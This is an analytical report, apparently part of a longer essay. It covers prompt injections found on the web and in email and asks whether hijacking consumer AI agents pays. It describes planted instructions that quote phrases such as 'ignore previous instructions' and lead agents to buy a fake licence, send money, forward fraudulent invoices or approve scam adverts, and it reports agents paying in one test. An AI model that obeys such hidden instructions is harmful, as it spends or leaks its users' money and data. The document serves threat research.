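Khodayari and colleagues measured how common planted instructions are on the web before testing how models respond to them. They searched about half of the pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had collected in October 2025, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and added matches from two search services for internet-connected servers. Many pages quote these phrases only to explain them, so the researchers checked all 31,206 matches, partly by hand. About half were real instructions to AI systems, with 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

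| Apparent aim | Injections | Websites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stopping the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing information | 13 | 10 |

Some injections have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but it mainly targets programs that copy websites' content, and a website's owner may only want to spoil the copy. Of the 13 attempts to steal information, nine were aimed at the developer's standing instructions and only four at other secrets. The researchers derived the categories from the injections they found, and none of the categories is theft of money, so requests for payment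 must have been rare or absent among the matches.

Other details also suggest that website owners, rather than criminals, placed the injections. About 80% of the injections were in the website's own content, and 1.4% were in comments and other posts by users. Of the pages the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier, two thirds already contained an injection. By comparison, the domains that hosted browser exploits in 2012 typically lasted only a few hours.

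There are probably far fewer people behind the injections than websites containing them. About 95% of the injections came from 54 templates, each a sentence or short text reused with small variations. One template appeared on 1,018 websites, half of all those affected, perhaps because those sites share an owner or a piece of software.

Among the Common Crawl pages, about one in 124,000 contained an injection. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would come across an injection about every four months, and an attempt to steal information about once in 330 years, even if all the pages with such attempts were in Common Crawl. But agents don't read random pages, and an attacker can manipulate search rankings to lead them to a particular page.

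The survey also missed some injections. Common Crawl contains no private email and little that requires a login, such as social media feeds. The search phrases could also miss text that is in other languages, heavily disguised, or worded like ordinary advice. For example, a page that simply tells an agent to buy a software licence may contain none of the 3,963 phrases. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections found directly told the model to replace its current task, but this is largely because the survey searched for phrases that do so. The more persuasive attacks that OpenAI compares to social engineering would be harder to find this way.

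In April 2026, Google published a survey of prompt injections in several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, promotion of businesses, and requests to add helpful context to summaries. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and others told the agent to delete the files on the user's computer. Most of the writers seemed to be individual website owners who were experimenting or joking. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

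The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would triple in a year. But Google gives no counts, and an increase of 32% could mean a rise from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The comparison covers only three months, and the archive doesn't contain exactly the same pages each time. The survey also leaves out most social media, which Google plans to study separately.

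Both surveys cover the web before consumer agents were widely used. Their latest data are from February 2026, nine months before Google made Gemini's task mode free in six countries. A criminal who planted a payment request on a web page in early 2026 would have reached few agents that could pay.

### Attempts to make agents pay

Security companies have found a few pages designed to get money from agents. Four of the 12 example injections that Unit 42 published in March 2026 were attempts to get a payment. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which Sewani wrote for the security company Forcepoint, added two more in April. The security company Zscaler described another in July.

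| What the page asks the agent to do | Amount | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send money through PayPal | $5,000 | Unit 42, Sewani |
| Buy running shoes | $45 | Unit 42 |
| Buy a licence for a fake programming tool | $3 | Zscaler |
| Subscribe to an AI service | Not given | Unit 42 |
| Make a donation to a site with 3D models | Not given | Unit 42 |
| Make a donation to another site | Not given | Sewani |

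The three reports overlap. Unit 42 and Sewani both include the $5,000 request, and the running-shoe site is on Zscaler's list of sites connected with the fake licence. The seven reported cases therefore come from at most about five operators. None of the reports mentions a victim who made one of these payments.

The fake licence is the most elaborate of these scams. Its operator manipulated search results so that an agent looking for a certain piece of Python code would find the scam page. The operator hid text on the page telling the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 key, by card or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. The page displayed a fake key after a cryptocurrency payment. The operator also had ten projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, each with a link to a similar page. The projects' names suggest tasks that consumers might give an agent, such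 as booking a restaurant or applying for a visa.

Zscaler tested the page on an agent with a simulated means of payment and no spending limit. The agent paid when running on four of the 26 models tested, two Llama models from Meta and two Gemini models from Google. This shows that the scam can work, but it doesn't measure how often it would succeed in real use, where many agents have spending limits or ask their users to confirm a payment.

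Cryptocurrency payments are public, so this is a rare case where researchers can look for victims by checking the operator's wallet. Zscaler reports that the wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than this page requested, and these may have come from earlier scams. Some agents may still have paid by card, which leaves no public record. The operator would need 167 payments of $3 to earn $500, the price of renting Blackhole for a month. But a small price also helps the criminal because it may fall below an agent's spending limit and the user may overlook it.

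The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes "financial losses" to the two campaigns that Zscaler describes, but Zscaler's own report doesn't mention any. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the database carries a disclaimer that its contents are not the OECD's official views. Anyone who counts incidents from this database could therefore include losses that nobody has confirmed.

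Some of the other examples may not be crimes. One of Sewani's ten pages contains instructions for the AI system to provide a secret key but not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest. Another page has an instruction to write a poem about corn, and a third has one to insert the word "cows" into summaries. A fourth has a hidden instruction labeled "AI funnies" in its code. That label could be accurate, although Sewani regards it as a disguise.

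Sewani's example of one of the most widespread techniques is a hidden instruction that tells the AI system to send its user to a particular website. Khodayari and colleagues found an instruction with very similar wording 1,262 times, but all on one website. Sewani also takes identical text on different sites as a sign of organised tools, but people copying a joke from one another would leave the same pattern.

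Forcepoint, Palo Alto Networks (Unit 42's parent company) and Zscaler all sell products that block such pages, so they benefit if customers consider the threat serious. Unit 42 writes that attackers are "actively" weaponising these injections, yet the most common aim in its own data, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. Press coverage can also make attacks seem more widespread. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* presented Google's and Forcepoint's findings together, under a title that fits Forcepoint's findings better than Google's. The companies' examples are still useful evidence that some people have tried to make agents pay, because anyone can inspect the text on a page, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

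### Attempts to get past AI reviewers and email filters

A more established criminal use of prompt injection is to help scams reach people. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported on a page that advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and fake customer comments. Hidden text told any AI system reviewing the advert to approve it. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page, hidden in various ways, so its author put far more work into injection than most website owners do. The intended victims were people who would buy the glasses, and the injection was meant only to get the advert past the AI reviewer. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad reviewer in actual use.

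Some malicious emails contain hidden text meant to make them seem harmless. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a message from 6 September 2025, disguised as a Booking.com invoice, with hidden text telling AI scanners to classify it as harmless. StrongestLayer, which reported the message, didn't describe it as an attempt to control the recipient's assistant. Other senders hide innocent text instead of instructions. A researcher told IT Brew about phishing emails with tiny hidden passages about sportswear or a love story. The researcher had seen a few dozen different examples in one week but had not seen the method work.

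Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts to fool AI security tools account for almost all of the prompt injections observed by their company, the email security firm Sublime Security. The sample comes from customers' email, so it would miss attacks through web pages, but it includes private messages that neither web survey could reach.

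The preference makes sense for criminals who already make money from phishing. They know how to profit from people who believe the message, and the attack doesn't require the recipient to have an agent. Suppose a filter normally lets 5% of a criminal's messages through and hidden text raises this to 6%. The criminal then reaches 20% more people by adding a few lines to each message. These figures are invented, but they show why even a slight effect on filters could be useful.

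These cases show that criminals have learned to write text aimed at AI systems, but the cases shouldn't count as hijacks of consumer agents. The targeted system belongs to an advertising platform or a security company, and a successful attack makes it reach the wrong verdict rather than spend a user's money or search a user's mailbox.

### Cases from the autumn of 2026

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a criminal campaign that targeted both people and their agents with the same emails. Sublime Security saw the campaign on 22 October. The emails went to companies' financial controllers and appeared to come from the founder or chief executive. They contained a fake invoice for around $88,000 from a real cybersecurity company and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. The criminals also used invisible text to instruct any agent that read the email to forward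 it, with the invoice, to what looked like an address for the company's accounts department.

Asking an agent to forward an invoice is a modest request compared with asking it to send $5,000. Forwarding invoices is a normal task for an office assistant and doesn't require access to a bank account. The accounts department might be more likely to pay an invoice that came from a colleague's address. If the agent ignored the instruction, the criminals could still deceive the financial controller in the ordinary way.

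Trent reports no loss. When Sublime tested the message on several models, some didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent doesn't mention any model forwarding the invoice. The targets were businesses, whose invoices are much larger than most payments a private person's agent would handle.

Sublime Security sells protection against such emails, so it had an obvious reason to publicise them. Its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists an announcement about stopping email injections on 21 October, one day before the company saw the campaign, and a report on the campaign five days later. This timing doesn't cast doubt on the emails themselves. Sublime describes the attacks as "fairly new", which fits the scarcity of other examples.

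Invisible text alone does not identify an attack on an agent. Microsoft (2026) reported in September on a high-volume phishing campaign that used the same kind of invisible characters as the October invoices. Researchers know these characters mainly as a way to hide instructions from people, but the phishers apparently used them for something else. A count of emails with such characters would therefore overstate the number of injections, perhaps by a lot if one campaign sent many of those emails.

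Attackers can also use an agent to put malware on its user's computer. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an attack that uses AGENTS.md, a file in which programmers leave instructions for coding agents. The result is more like that of a drive-by download than a fraudulent payment is, because the malware could stay on the computer after the agent had finished its task, and the attacker could make money from it in all the usual ways. This method suits agents that can run programs on their users' computers, which many shopping and email agents can't.

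### Tools for sale

Drive-by attacks grew once criminals could buy the parts from specialists, so adverts for injection tools deserve attention even if there have been few attacks. In July 2026, Proofpoint found such tools advertised from about $150 a month. They generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, but Proofpoint doesn't describe any attacks that customers have carried out with them. It had not seen criminals use hidden instructions regularly or on a large scale, and suggests this may be because attacks on people still work.

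Proofpoint also sells email security, so it has the same interest in the threat as the other companies. But it acknowledges that most reporting on prompt injection so far has come from research and speculation rather than real attacks. This doesn't help its sales, which makes its account of the current situation more credible. Its warning that organisations will encounter these methods in the near future is a forecast.

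At least one of the tools may not work as advertised. The PDF generator put its instruction in a part of the file that an agent might never read, and Proofpoint considers it debatable whether the instruction would have any effect. A buyer could find out only by testing the tool on an agent. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental, so the sellers may be testing them too.

An advert for a tool doesn't show that anyone has bought it. On the anonymous markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied, sellers offered exploits but earned very little from them. Nobody has published comparable sales estimates for injection tools, so their sales could be anywhere from zero to substantial.

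Buyers also have cheap alternatives. Many injections on the web are a single sentence that anyone can copy, and PIMiner's code for tuning better ones is public. To compete, a generator would have to save its customers time or produce attacks that work more often. The price would hardly matter to a successful invoice fraudster, since one payment of $88,000, even after the 10% discount, would cover a $150 monthly subscription for 44 years. Someone running the $3 licence scam would need 50 payments a month to cover it.

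### A comparison with the early exploit kits

MPack, one of the first exploit kits, appeared in 2006. In 2009, buyers of the Phoenix kit still had to run their own servers, but by 2012 criminals could rent Blackhole ready to use. The injection tools of 2026 are also available by subscription, at less than a third of Blackhole's monthly price. But they only write the attack, leaving the buyer to carry it out, whereas Blackhole did both.

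Attacks on agents look closer to how widespread drive-by downloads were before 2007. In 2007, Provos and colleagues found malicious pages on about 180,000 websites. Khodayari and colleagues found injections of any kind on 2,042 websites, and only ten of those sites tried to steal information. But Provos and colleagues looked for pages that actually attacked a browser, while Khodayari and colleagues counted instructions whether or not any agent would follow them. The gap in actual harm may therefore be wider than the gap in these counts, unless the phrases Khodayari and colleagues searched for missed many injections.

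Injection tools won't necessarily follow the path of exploit kits with a delay of about twenty years. People remember MPack because exploit kits later became a large business, and many other criminal products probably disappeared without anyone studying them. Buyers of the early kits also already knew how to make money from infected computers. No one has yet shown a reliable way to make money from hijacked consumer agents, so sellers of injection tools can't count on the same demand.

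Attacks on agents are also harder to detect than drive-by downloads were. A researcher could open a malicious page on a test computer and watch it install a program, and the program often stayed on victims' computers for security companies to find. But a planted instruction may work on one agent and fail on another, and the only trace may be in the agent's record of its session. A user who notices a strange card payment will probably report it to the bank as ordinary card fraud, without checking which pages the agent read.

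The lack of confirmed losses is therefore stronger evidence against large thefts than against small ones. Someone who lost $5,000 would have good reason to find out how it happened, and a security company that learned of the case would have good reason to publish it. A $3 charge for a software licence could go unnoticed on many card statements, especially if the user had asked the agent to get some software working.

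## When does it pay to attack agents, and how large could the trade become?

Few criminals seem to have tried to make money by attacking consumer agents so far. They may have been slow to notice the opportunity, or it may not be worth taking. A simple model of the attacker's costs and income shows when an attack would pay.

### The attacker's monthly profit

Suppose an attacker pays to put a planted instruction in front of a number of readers each month. Some of the readers are agents, some of those agents carry out the instruction, and each of these hijacks earns a certain amount on average. The attacker profits if that income is greater than the price of the readers plus any costs that don't depend on how many readers there are:

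monthly profit = E(a·s·v − c) − F

- E is the number of exposures the attacker buys, counting people as well as agents.
- a is the share of those exposures in which the reader is an agent.
- s is the success rate, the share of exposed agents that the attacker hijacks.
- v is the average net income per hijack, after refunds, fees and commissions. The average includes hijacks that earn nothing.
- c is the cost of one exposure.
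- F is the fixed monthly cost, such as a subscription to an attack tool.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states the same condition more generally. The average gain from an attack, counting failed attempts, must exceed its average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money.

Each hijack costs c ÷ (a·s), excluding the fixed cost. In 2012 a thousand visits cost up to $3. At that price and a success rate of 0.2%, a hijack costs $1.50 if every visitor is an agent and $30 if one visitor in twenty is. The table shows the result for an attacker who buys a million visits at this price and pays $150 a month for a tool.

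| | Every visitor is an agent | One visitor in twenty is an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hijacks | 2,000 | 100 |
| Profit at $1.25 per hijack | −$650 | −$3,025 |
| Profit at $10 per hijack | $16,850 | −$2,150 |
| Profit at $50 per hijack | $96,850 | $1,850 |

The lowest income, $1.25, is the average revenue from a fake antivirus installation before refunds and commissions. An attacker who earned that much per hijack would lose money here even if people never visited the page.

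Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even agent share, the smallest share of agents at which the attacker doesn't lose money:

a = (c + F/E) ÷ (s·v)

The fixed cost hardly matters to a large operation. At the assumed price of $3 per thousand visits, the $150 subscription adds 5% to the cost of a million visits, but it costs five times as much as 10,000 visits. The next table uses the same price and leaves out the subscription.

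| Income per hijack | Success rate 0.2% | Success rate 1% | Success rate 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 | Impossible | Impossible | 30% |
| $1.25 | Impossible | 24% | 2.4% |
| $10 | 15% | 3% | 0.3% |
| $50 | 3% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

"Impossible" means that the attacker would lose money even if every visitor were an agent. Doubling either the success rate or the income per hijack halves the share of agents the attacker needs to break even. If visits cost $0.80 per thousand, the bottom of the 2012 range, every share in the table would fall by almost three quarters.

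### Compliance is not yet income

The success rate and the income per hijack have to refer to the same event. In the earlier example of 10,000 exposed agents, 200 followed the instruction but only five earned the attacker money. At $50 each, they brought in $250, or 2.5 cents per exposed agent. The formula gives this answer with a success rate of 2% and an average income of $1.25, or with 0.05% and $50. Multiplying the 2% compliance rate by the $50 payment would give $1 per agent, which is forty times too much.

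An attacker can manipulate a share-trading agent and still earn little. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, false news changed the agent's decision in 62% of trials, compared with 14% for conventional prompt injections. But they counted any change in the action or the number of shares as a success, including changes the attacker might not want. Even when an agent spends $16,000 as the attacker intended, they estimate that the attacker gains around $10, less than 0.1% of the amount spent.

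Income per hijack may also fall as the number of hijacks rises. Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves with stolen passwords need money mules, people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that the bank can't recover. A mule can receive only one or two transfers before the bank starts to reject them, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords does. An attacker who made a thousand agents send bank transfers would also need mules, and hijacking another thousand agents wouldn't bring in more money without more of them.

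### How many visitors are agents?

The best available figure for agents' share of website visitors comes from *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026). Packer runs a service that detects automated visitors. Of 9.8 million visitors in the 30 days to 28 November 2026, 0.2% were agents using a real browser on a person's behalf, and 44% were other kinds of bots. Excluding those other bots, agents were 0.35% of visitors, or about one in 300.

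The service was two months old and had a few dozen customers, many of whom probably signed up because they had trouble with bots. Its count also leaves out AI systems that fetch a page's text without opening a browser. These can read a planted instruction, although many only answer questions and couldn't spend the user's money. Still, the low count is easier to believe because Packer sells agent detection and would benefit from a higher one.

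Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, also points to a small share. It attributes 35% of visits to bots. The bot types it lists add up to 99.9% of bot traffic without including agents that use a browser, which leaves about 0.1% of bot traffic for such agents, or roughly 0.04% of all visits. This estimate may be too low because, as PPC Land points out, several agents look like ordinary browsers in a website's statistics.

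Figures for bots in general are much higher and shouldn't be used for agents. According to Fortune (2026), the internet company Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of web page requests in June to bots. That is nearly 300 times Packer's figure for agents, but most of those bots index pages for search engines, copy text or check websites, and have no user whose money an attacker could take.

Agent traffic is growing very fast from this low base. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports data from the security company HUMAN on the websites it protects. Agents made 2.6 times as many requests in October as in September, and about eight times as many as in August. Muse accounted for 59% of October's requests and OpenAI's products for about 30%. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day. *Half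 the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that another security company, DataDome, measured much slower growth of 41.5% for the whole third quarter, which ended before the October surge in HUMAN's data.

These growth rates can't sensibly be projected far ahead. Packer compares such projections to predicting a toddler's height from a newborn's growth. If the agent share rose 2.6-fold every month, it would go from 0.35% to 24% in less than five months, but it would also pass 100% within six. If it doubled every year, it would take about six years to reach 24%.

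Agents reach the pages where people spend money. Packer cites a Microsoft study of 5.2 million agent sessions, in which 25% reached a checkout page and 20% submitted a form. In HUMAN Security's October data, only 1.9% of agent requests were for checkout pages, while 85% were for product and search pages. These results may be consistent, because one session includes many requests. If a typical session had 13 requests and a quarter of sessions made one checkout request, 1.9% of all requests would be for checkout pages. HUMAN had put the checkout share at 2.3% in 2025, so agents haven't clearly become more likely to buy, but there are now many more of them.

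An agent that reaches a checkout may not make a purchase. It may only be looking up the delivery charge, or the user may have to complete the payment. None of these companies gives a number for completed purchases, which would be a better guide to what a hijack could earn.

### What the present agent share means for an attacker

If agents make 0.35% of visits, a thousand visits bought for $3 include three or four from agents. Each hijack then costs $86 in visits at a success rate of 1%, or $429 at 0.2%. Both figures are far above most estimates of what a hijack could earn, so buying ordinary web visits to find agents is a bad business in 2026.

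Those agents also wouldn't all be vulnerable to the same text. An attack that worked only on Muse would fail against the other 41% of agent traffic, reducing the effective agent share from 0.35% to about 0.2%.

Blackhole infected 9–14% of visitors, or one in every seven to eleven. Those visitors included some with nothing to exploit, so the equivalent rate for agents is a·s, the agent share of visits multiplied by the success rate against agents. With an agent share of 0.35% and a success rate of 1%, that is one hijack per 29,000 visits.

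An attacker could improve these odds by choosing pages that attract agents. Herley shows how hard such selection is when good targets are rare. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker must find a characteristic about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. Similarly, an attacker who needs an agent share of 15% and starts from 0.35% must find pages that an agent is about 50 times as likely to visit as a person is. Documentation for agents' own tools might qualify, but an ordinary shopping page probably wouldn't.

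Free exposures change the result much more. If c is zero, the attacker only has to cover the fixed cost. At $1.25 per hijack and a success rate of 1%, the attacker would need to expose 12,000 agents a month to cover a $150 subscription. At the present agent share, that takes 3.4 million visits, which is a lot for a new website. An attacker could reach that number by getting an instruction onto someone else's large site.

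### Why most possible attacks never happen

Researchers have shown many ways to hijack agents, but criminals rarely use them. Ordinary computers had a similar gap between possible and actual attacks. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) asks why most internet users get through the year unharmed although most of them neglect some precaution. It argues that a mass attack has to make money on average over everyone it targets, so the attacker can't pick the weakest point of each person's defences. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the accounts would yield.

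Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost, and lists drive-by downloads as an example. That is true of writing the exploit, but an operator who bought visitors paid twice as much for twice as many. Similarly, an attacker who posts a comment on a popular page can reach more agents at little extra cost, while one who uses an advertising campaign has to buy more ads.

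Language models weaken part of this argument. In 2011, researching individual victims took human labour, so Herley could treat any attack that needed such research as too expensive for the mass market. By 2025, using a model to search an employee's mailbox for passwords cost 40 to 67 cents. Attackers still pay for each victim they research, but a victim no longer has to be rich to cover that cost. Some attacks that were possible but unprofitable in 2011 may therefore be profitable now.

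Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain why criminals may ignore even a profitable new method for a while. In their model, an attacker pays a large fixed cost to develop an exploit and very little to keep using it. The number of computers it works on falls as owners install patches. If N computers are vulnerable at the start and owners patch at a rate λ, then

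N·e^(−λt)

computers remain vulnerable after time t. The attacker could develop a second exploit at any time, but it only adds the computers that the first one can't reach. While the first still works on most of them, the extra income doesn't justify the cost, so the attacker waits.

The researchers tested this on records from Symantec's security software, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks on similar computers to see whether the second used the same flaw as the first. The second attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. The records don't show the attackers' reasons, so a shortage of skill could also explain the delay.

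Two of the model's quantities differ for agents. Developing an attack can cost as little as $20 to $100, so attackers have much less reason to delay it. But the company that runs an agent can update it for all users at once, so λ could be very high and the income from a new attack is uncertain. Allodi and colleagues say that their assumptions would need revising if defenders could recognise every variant of an attack.

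For a criminal who already cheats people, the larger fixed cost is probably learning how to collect money from agents. Nobody sells a proven method, so the first attackers would have to fund their own trial and error. Google expects attacks to become more worthwhile because more capable agents are more valuable targets and criminals can use agents to automate the work. In the profit formula, the first change raises v and the second lowers F.

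### The Mac as a test

Apple's Macs offer a test of when criminals start to attack a minority. They ran a different operating system from Windows computers, so Windows malware didn't work on them, and for years criminals mostly left them alone. In 2008 Adam O'Donnell used game theory to predict when that would change. O'Donnell assumed that all computers are equally valuable, that every Windows user has antivirus software which blocks 80% of new malware, and that no Mac user has any. An article on the news site MacSurfer gives the equation. If m is the Macs' share of all computers and d is the share of malware that antivirus software blocks, attacks on both systems pay equally well when

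(1 − d)(1 − m) = m, so m = (1 − d) ÷ (2 − d).

If antivirus software blocks 80% of attacks on Windows, Macs become worth attacking at a market share of 16.7%. *Musings* (2012) in ;login: points out that Macs had only about 11% when the Flashback malware infected some 700,000 of them in early 2012. O'Donnell attributed this to antivirus software improving more than expected, which made Windows less attractive. A test in March 2012 found that even the weakest product detected 93% of malware samples. Putting 93% into the equation lowers the threshold to 6.5%.

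The corrected threshold predicted the attack too early, since Macs had passed 6.5% years before Flashback, while the original predicted it too late. The best product in the same test detected 99.7%, which would put the threshold at 0.3%. Plausible inputs therefore give thresholds from 0.3% to 16.7%, a range too wide to date the start of an attack wave. The real detection rate for fresh malware was also probably lower than in the test, since criminals kept repacking their files to avoid detection.

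O'Donnell acknowledged that the equation leaves out the cost of switching to a new system, which may explain the delay. According to Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, criminals could buy Windows malware on the black market, but they had to build their own to attack Macs because there was no real market for Mac malware or the tools to write it. Attackers targeting agents were in a similar position until the first injection tools went on sale.

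The criminals behind Flashback had two advantages that market share doesn't measure. Securelist's *The anatomy of Flashfake. Part 1* describes how they spread the malware in March 2012 through an existing criminal partner programme, which took visitors from tens of thousands of compromised blogs. The programme checked each visitor's operating system and browser, then chose exploits to match. Flashback's operators could therefore get Mac users without needing a use for everyone else. They also exploited a Java flaw that Oracle, Java's maker, had patched in February but Apple didn't patch until April, so even careful Mac owners had no patch to install for about seven weeks.

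In the profit formula, the partner programme brought *a* to nearly 100%, and Apple's delay raised *s*. A seller of web visits could in principle separate agents from other visitors, since companies like Packer's already recognise them. But at agents' present share of traffic, the seller would need 286,000 visitors to find a thousand agents. Those visitors would cost $857 at $3 per thousand, so the agents would be cheap only if another criminal paid for the human visitors. Mac traffic was cheap to separate because the Windows users already had buyers.

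Flashback earned much less than Symantec first estimated. iTnews' *Mac Flashback hijacked $10k a day* reports the early estimate of up to $10,000 a day, which Symantec based on another click-fraud scheme, where 25,000 computers earned up to $450 a day. Symantec later found that the part of Flashback that faked ad clicks was on only about 10,000 of the more than 600,000 infected Macs, and that it earned $14,000 in three weeks, or $667 a day. MacRumors' *Security Firm Symantec Analyzes the Profitability of the OSX.Flashback Botnet* (2012) reports that the criminals may have collected none of this money, because they apparently failed to complete the steps the ad companies required before paying.

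Each Mac with the click-fraud component earned about 6.7 cents a day on paper, while a computer infected with ZeroAccess earned the botnet's operators at most 3.7 cents. The Macs were valuable enough, but the attackers failed to collect the money, and a Symantec manager told Dark Reading that the publicity may have been the cause. The infection also shrank quickly. Kaspersky's *Cyber Threats in April 2012* reports a total of more than 748,000 infected Macs by the end of April, with 112,528 still active in May.

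The first large attack on agents could likewise hijack many of them and attract a lot of attention but earn little money. Early estimates of the attackers' income would deserve suspicion, especially if they came from multiplying the number of victims by the income per victim in a different crime.

### Phones as a second test

If a large number of users were enough to attract drive-by attacks, smartphones should have suffered more of them than computers. There were more than 2.5 billion Android phones when *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) examined how unwanted apps reached them. The study used a security company's records from 12 million devices between June and September 2019, and counted both malware and less harmful nuisances such as adware.

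Between 10% and 24% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app in those four months, so phones were a target. But the apps rarely came straight from the web. Downloads from web pages made up less than 0.1% of all installations, although they were riskier than average. Google's official app store accounted for 67% of unwanted installations, although only 0.6% of the apps installed from it were unwanted. Pay-per-install services accounted for at most 4% of unwanted installations, compared with over a quarter on Windows.

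Android's design probably explains much of this difference. By default, a phone installs apps only from the official store, and an ordinary app must ask the user before installing another. An attacker who got an app past the store's review could reach users without defeating those restrictions. The records show that web pages were a minor source of unwanted apps, but they don't rule out browser attacks on phones, because an exploit that took over a phone without installing an app would leave no trace in them.

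The comparison suggests that a large population of agents will attract abuse, but not what form the abuse will take. If developers make planted text an unreliable way to attack agents but let users install add-ons freely, criminals may concentrate on the add-ons. The resulting trade could be large but work very differently from drive-by downloads.

### Adding an injection to a scam aimed at people

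Proofpoint speculates that criminals haven't turned to agents in large numbers because attacking people is still highly effective. This makes sense if a criminal has to choose. O'Donnell's equation can describe that choice with people in place of Windows computers and agents in place of Macs. If exposing one agent to an attack is worth r times as much as exposing one person to a scam, the criminal should switch when agents make up more than

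1 ÷ (1 + r)

of the readers. With r = 10, the threshold is 9%. At an agent share of 0.35%, exposing an agent would have to be worth about 285 times as much as exposing a person.

Nothing forces the criminal to choose, however. A scam page can carry a visible story for people and a hidden instruction for agents, and the people have already paid for the visits. The criminals behind the October 2026 invoice emails took this approach. For them, c is zero, and the injection is worth adding if

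E·a·s·v > extra fixed cost + income lost from people.

At the present agent share, with a success rate of 1% and $1.25 per hijack, a million visitors would bring in an extra $44. That might be enough for a criminal to add a free instruction copied from the web. One who spent $100 developing a better instruction would need 2.3 million visitors to recover the cost. If agents made up 5% of visitors, the extra income would rise to $625 per million.

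Hidden text can reduce what a scam earns from people, because it gives security software another reason to block the page. A scam that just breaks even when visits cost $3 per thousand takes in $3,000 per million visitors. A 1.5% drop in that income would cancel the $44 gain. Criminals with a profitable scam therefore have a good reason not to add hidden text for now, even though adding it costs nothing.

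That reason would weaken as agents became more common. Proofpoint's argument explains why few criminals specialise in agents, but it gives little reason to think criminals won't attack them as a sideline. The first sign of a growing trade may be an increase in ordinary scams that include a hidden instruction for agents, rather than pages built only for agents.

### Three estimates for 2027

The total income of everyone who hijacks consumer agents in a year is

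agents in use × attacks each agent reads × success rate × net income per hijack.

The table's three estimates for 2027 leave out both companies that plant recommendations for their own products and traders who profit from false news.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents in regular use | 20 million | 100 million | 300 million |
| Attacks each agent reads in the year | 0.1 | 1 | 24 |
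| Success rate | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| Net income per hijack | $0.10 | $1.25 | $5 |
| Hijacks | 2,000 | 1 million | 144 million |
| Attackers' total income | $200 | $1.25 million | $720 million |
| Income per thousand agents exposed | $0.10 | $12.50 | $100 |
| Agent share needed to buy visits at $3 per thousand | Impossible | 24% | 3% |

The assumptions vary in quality:

- **Agents in use.** Muse alone has more than 10 million users, and Google offers its agent to hundreds of millions of people, many of whom will never use it. All three figures are guesses within that range.
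- **Attacks read.** In 2007, 1.3% of Google searches returned a malicious page. An agent that did five searches a day and opened every result would have met such pages about 24 times a year, which is the high figure. For the low figure, an agent that read 30 random web pages a day in 2025 would have met an injection of any kind about once in 11 years. The low figure of 0.1 is close to that rate, and the middle one is a guess.
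- **Success rate.** The low and high figures roughly match the range for a single try against Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test. The middle figure is the average first-try rate of human competitors. Weaker models could do much worse.
- **Income per hijack.** The figures come from older crimes: the lowest American price of an install in 2011, the average income from a fake antivirus installation, and slightly less than Cisco's estimate for a computer infected through Angler.

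The low estimate is no trade at all, which is consistent with the lack of confirmed losses so far. The middle estimate would give 40 criminals about $31,000 each before costs. Their combined revenue would be less than half of the $2.7 million that, according to Herley, one botnet earned while sending a third of the world's spam in 2010. The high estimate is many times what Cisco thought the Angler group made in a year. It also implies that attackers would hijack the average agent about once every two years. Users and developers would surely react before it got that far, so a trade of this size would be unlikely to last a full year.

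These totals are income before costs. Even under the high estimate, an attacker who bought ordinary visits would break even only if agents made up 3% of them, almost nine times Packer's figure. Unless agents become much more common, attackers will have to rely on email, comments, search results and other channels where they don't pay for every human reader.

To see which assumption matters most, the next table starts from the middle estimate and changes one input at a time.

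| Input changed | Total with the low value | Total with the high value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents in regular use | $250,000 | $3.75 million |
| Attacks each agent reads | $125,000 | $30 million |
| Success rate | $125,000 | $2.5 million |
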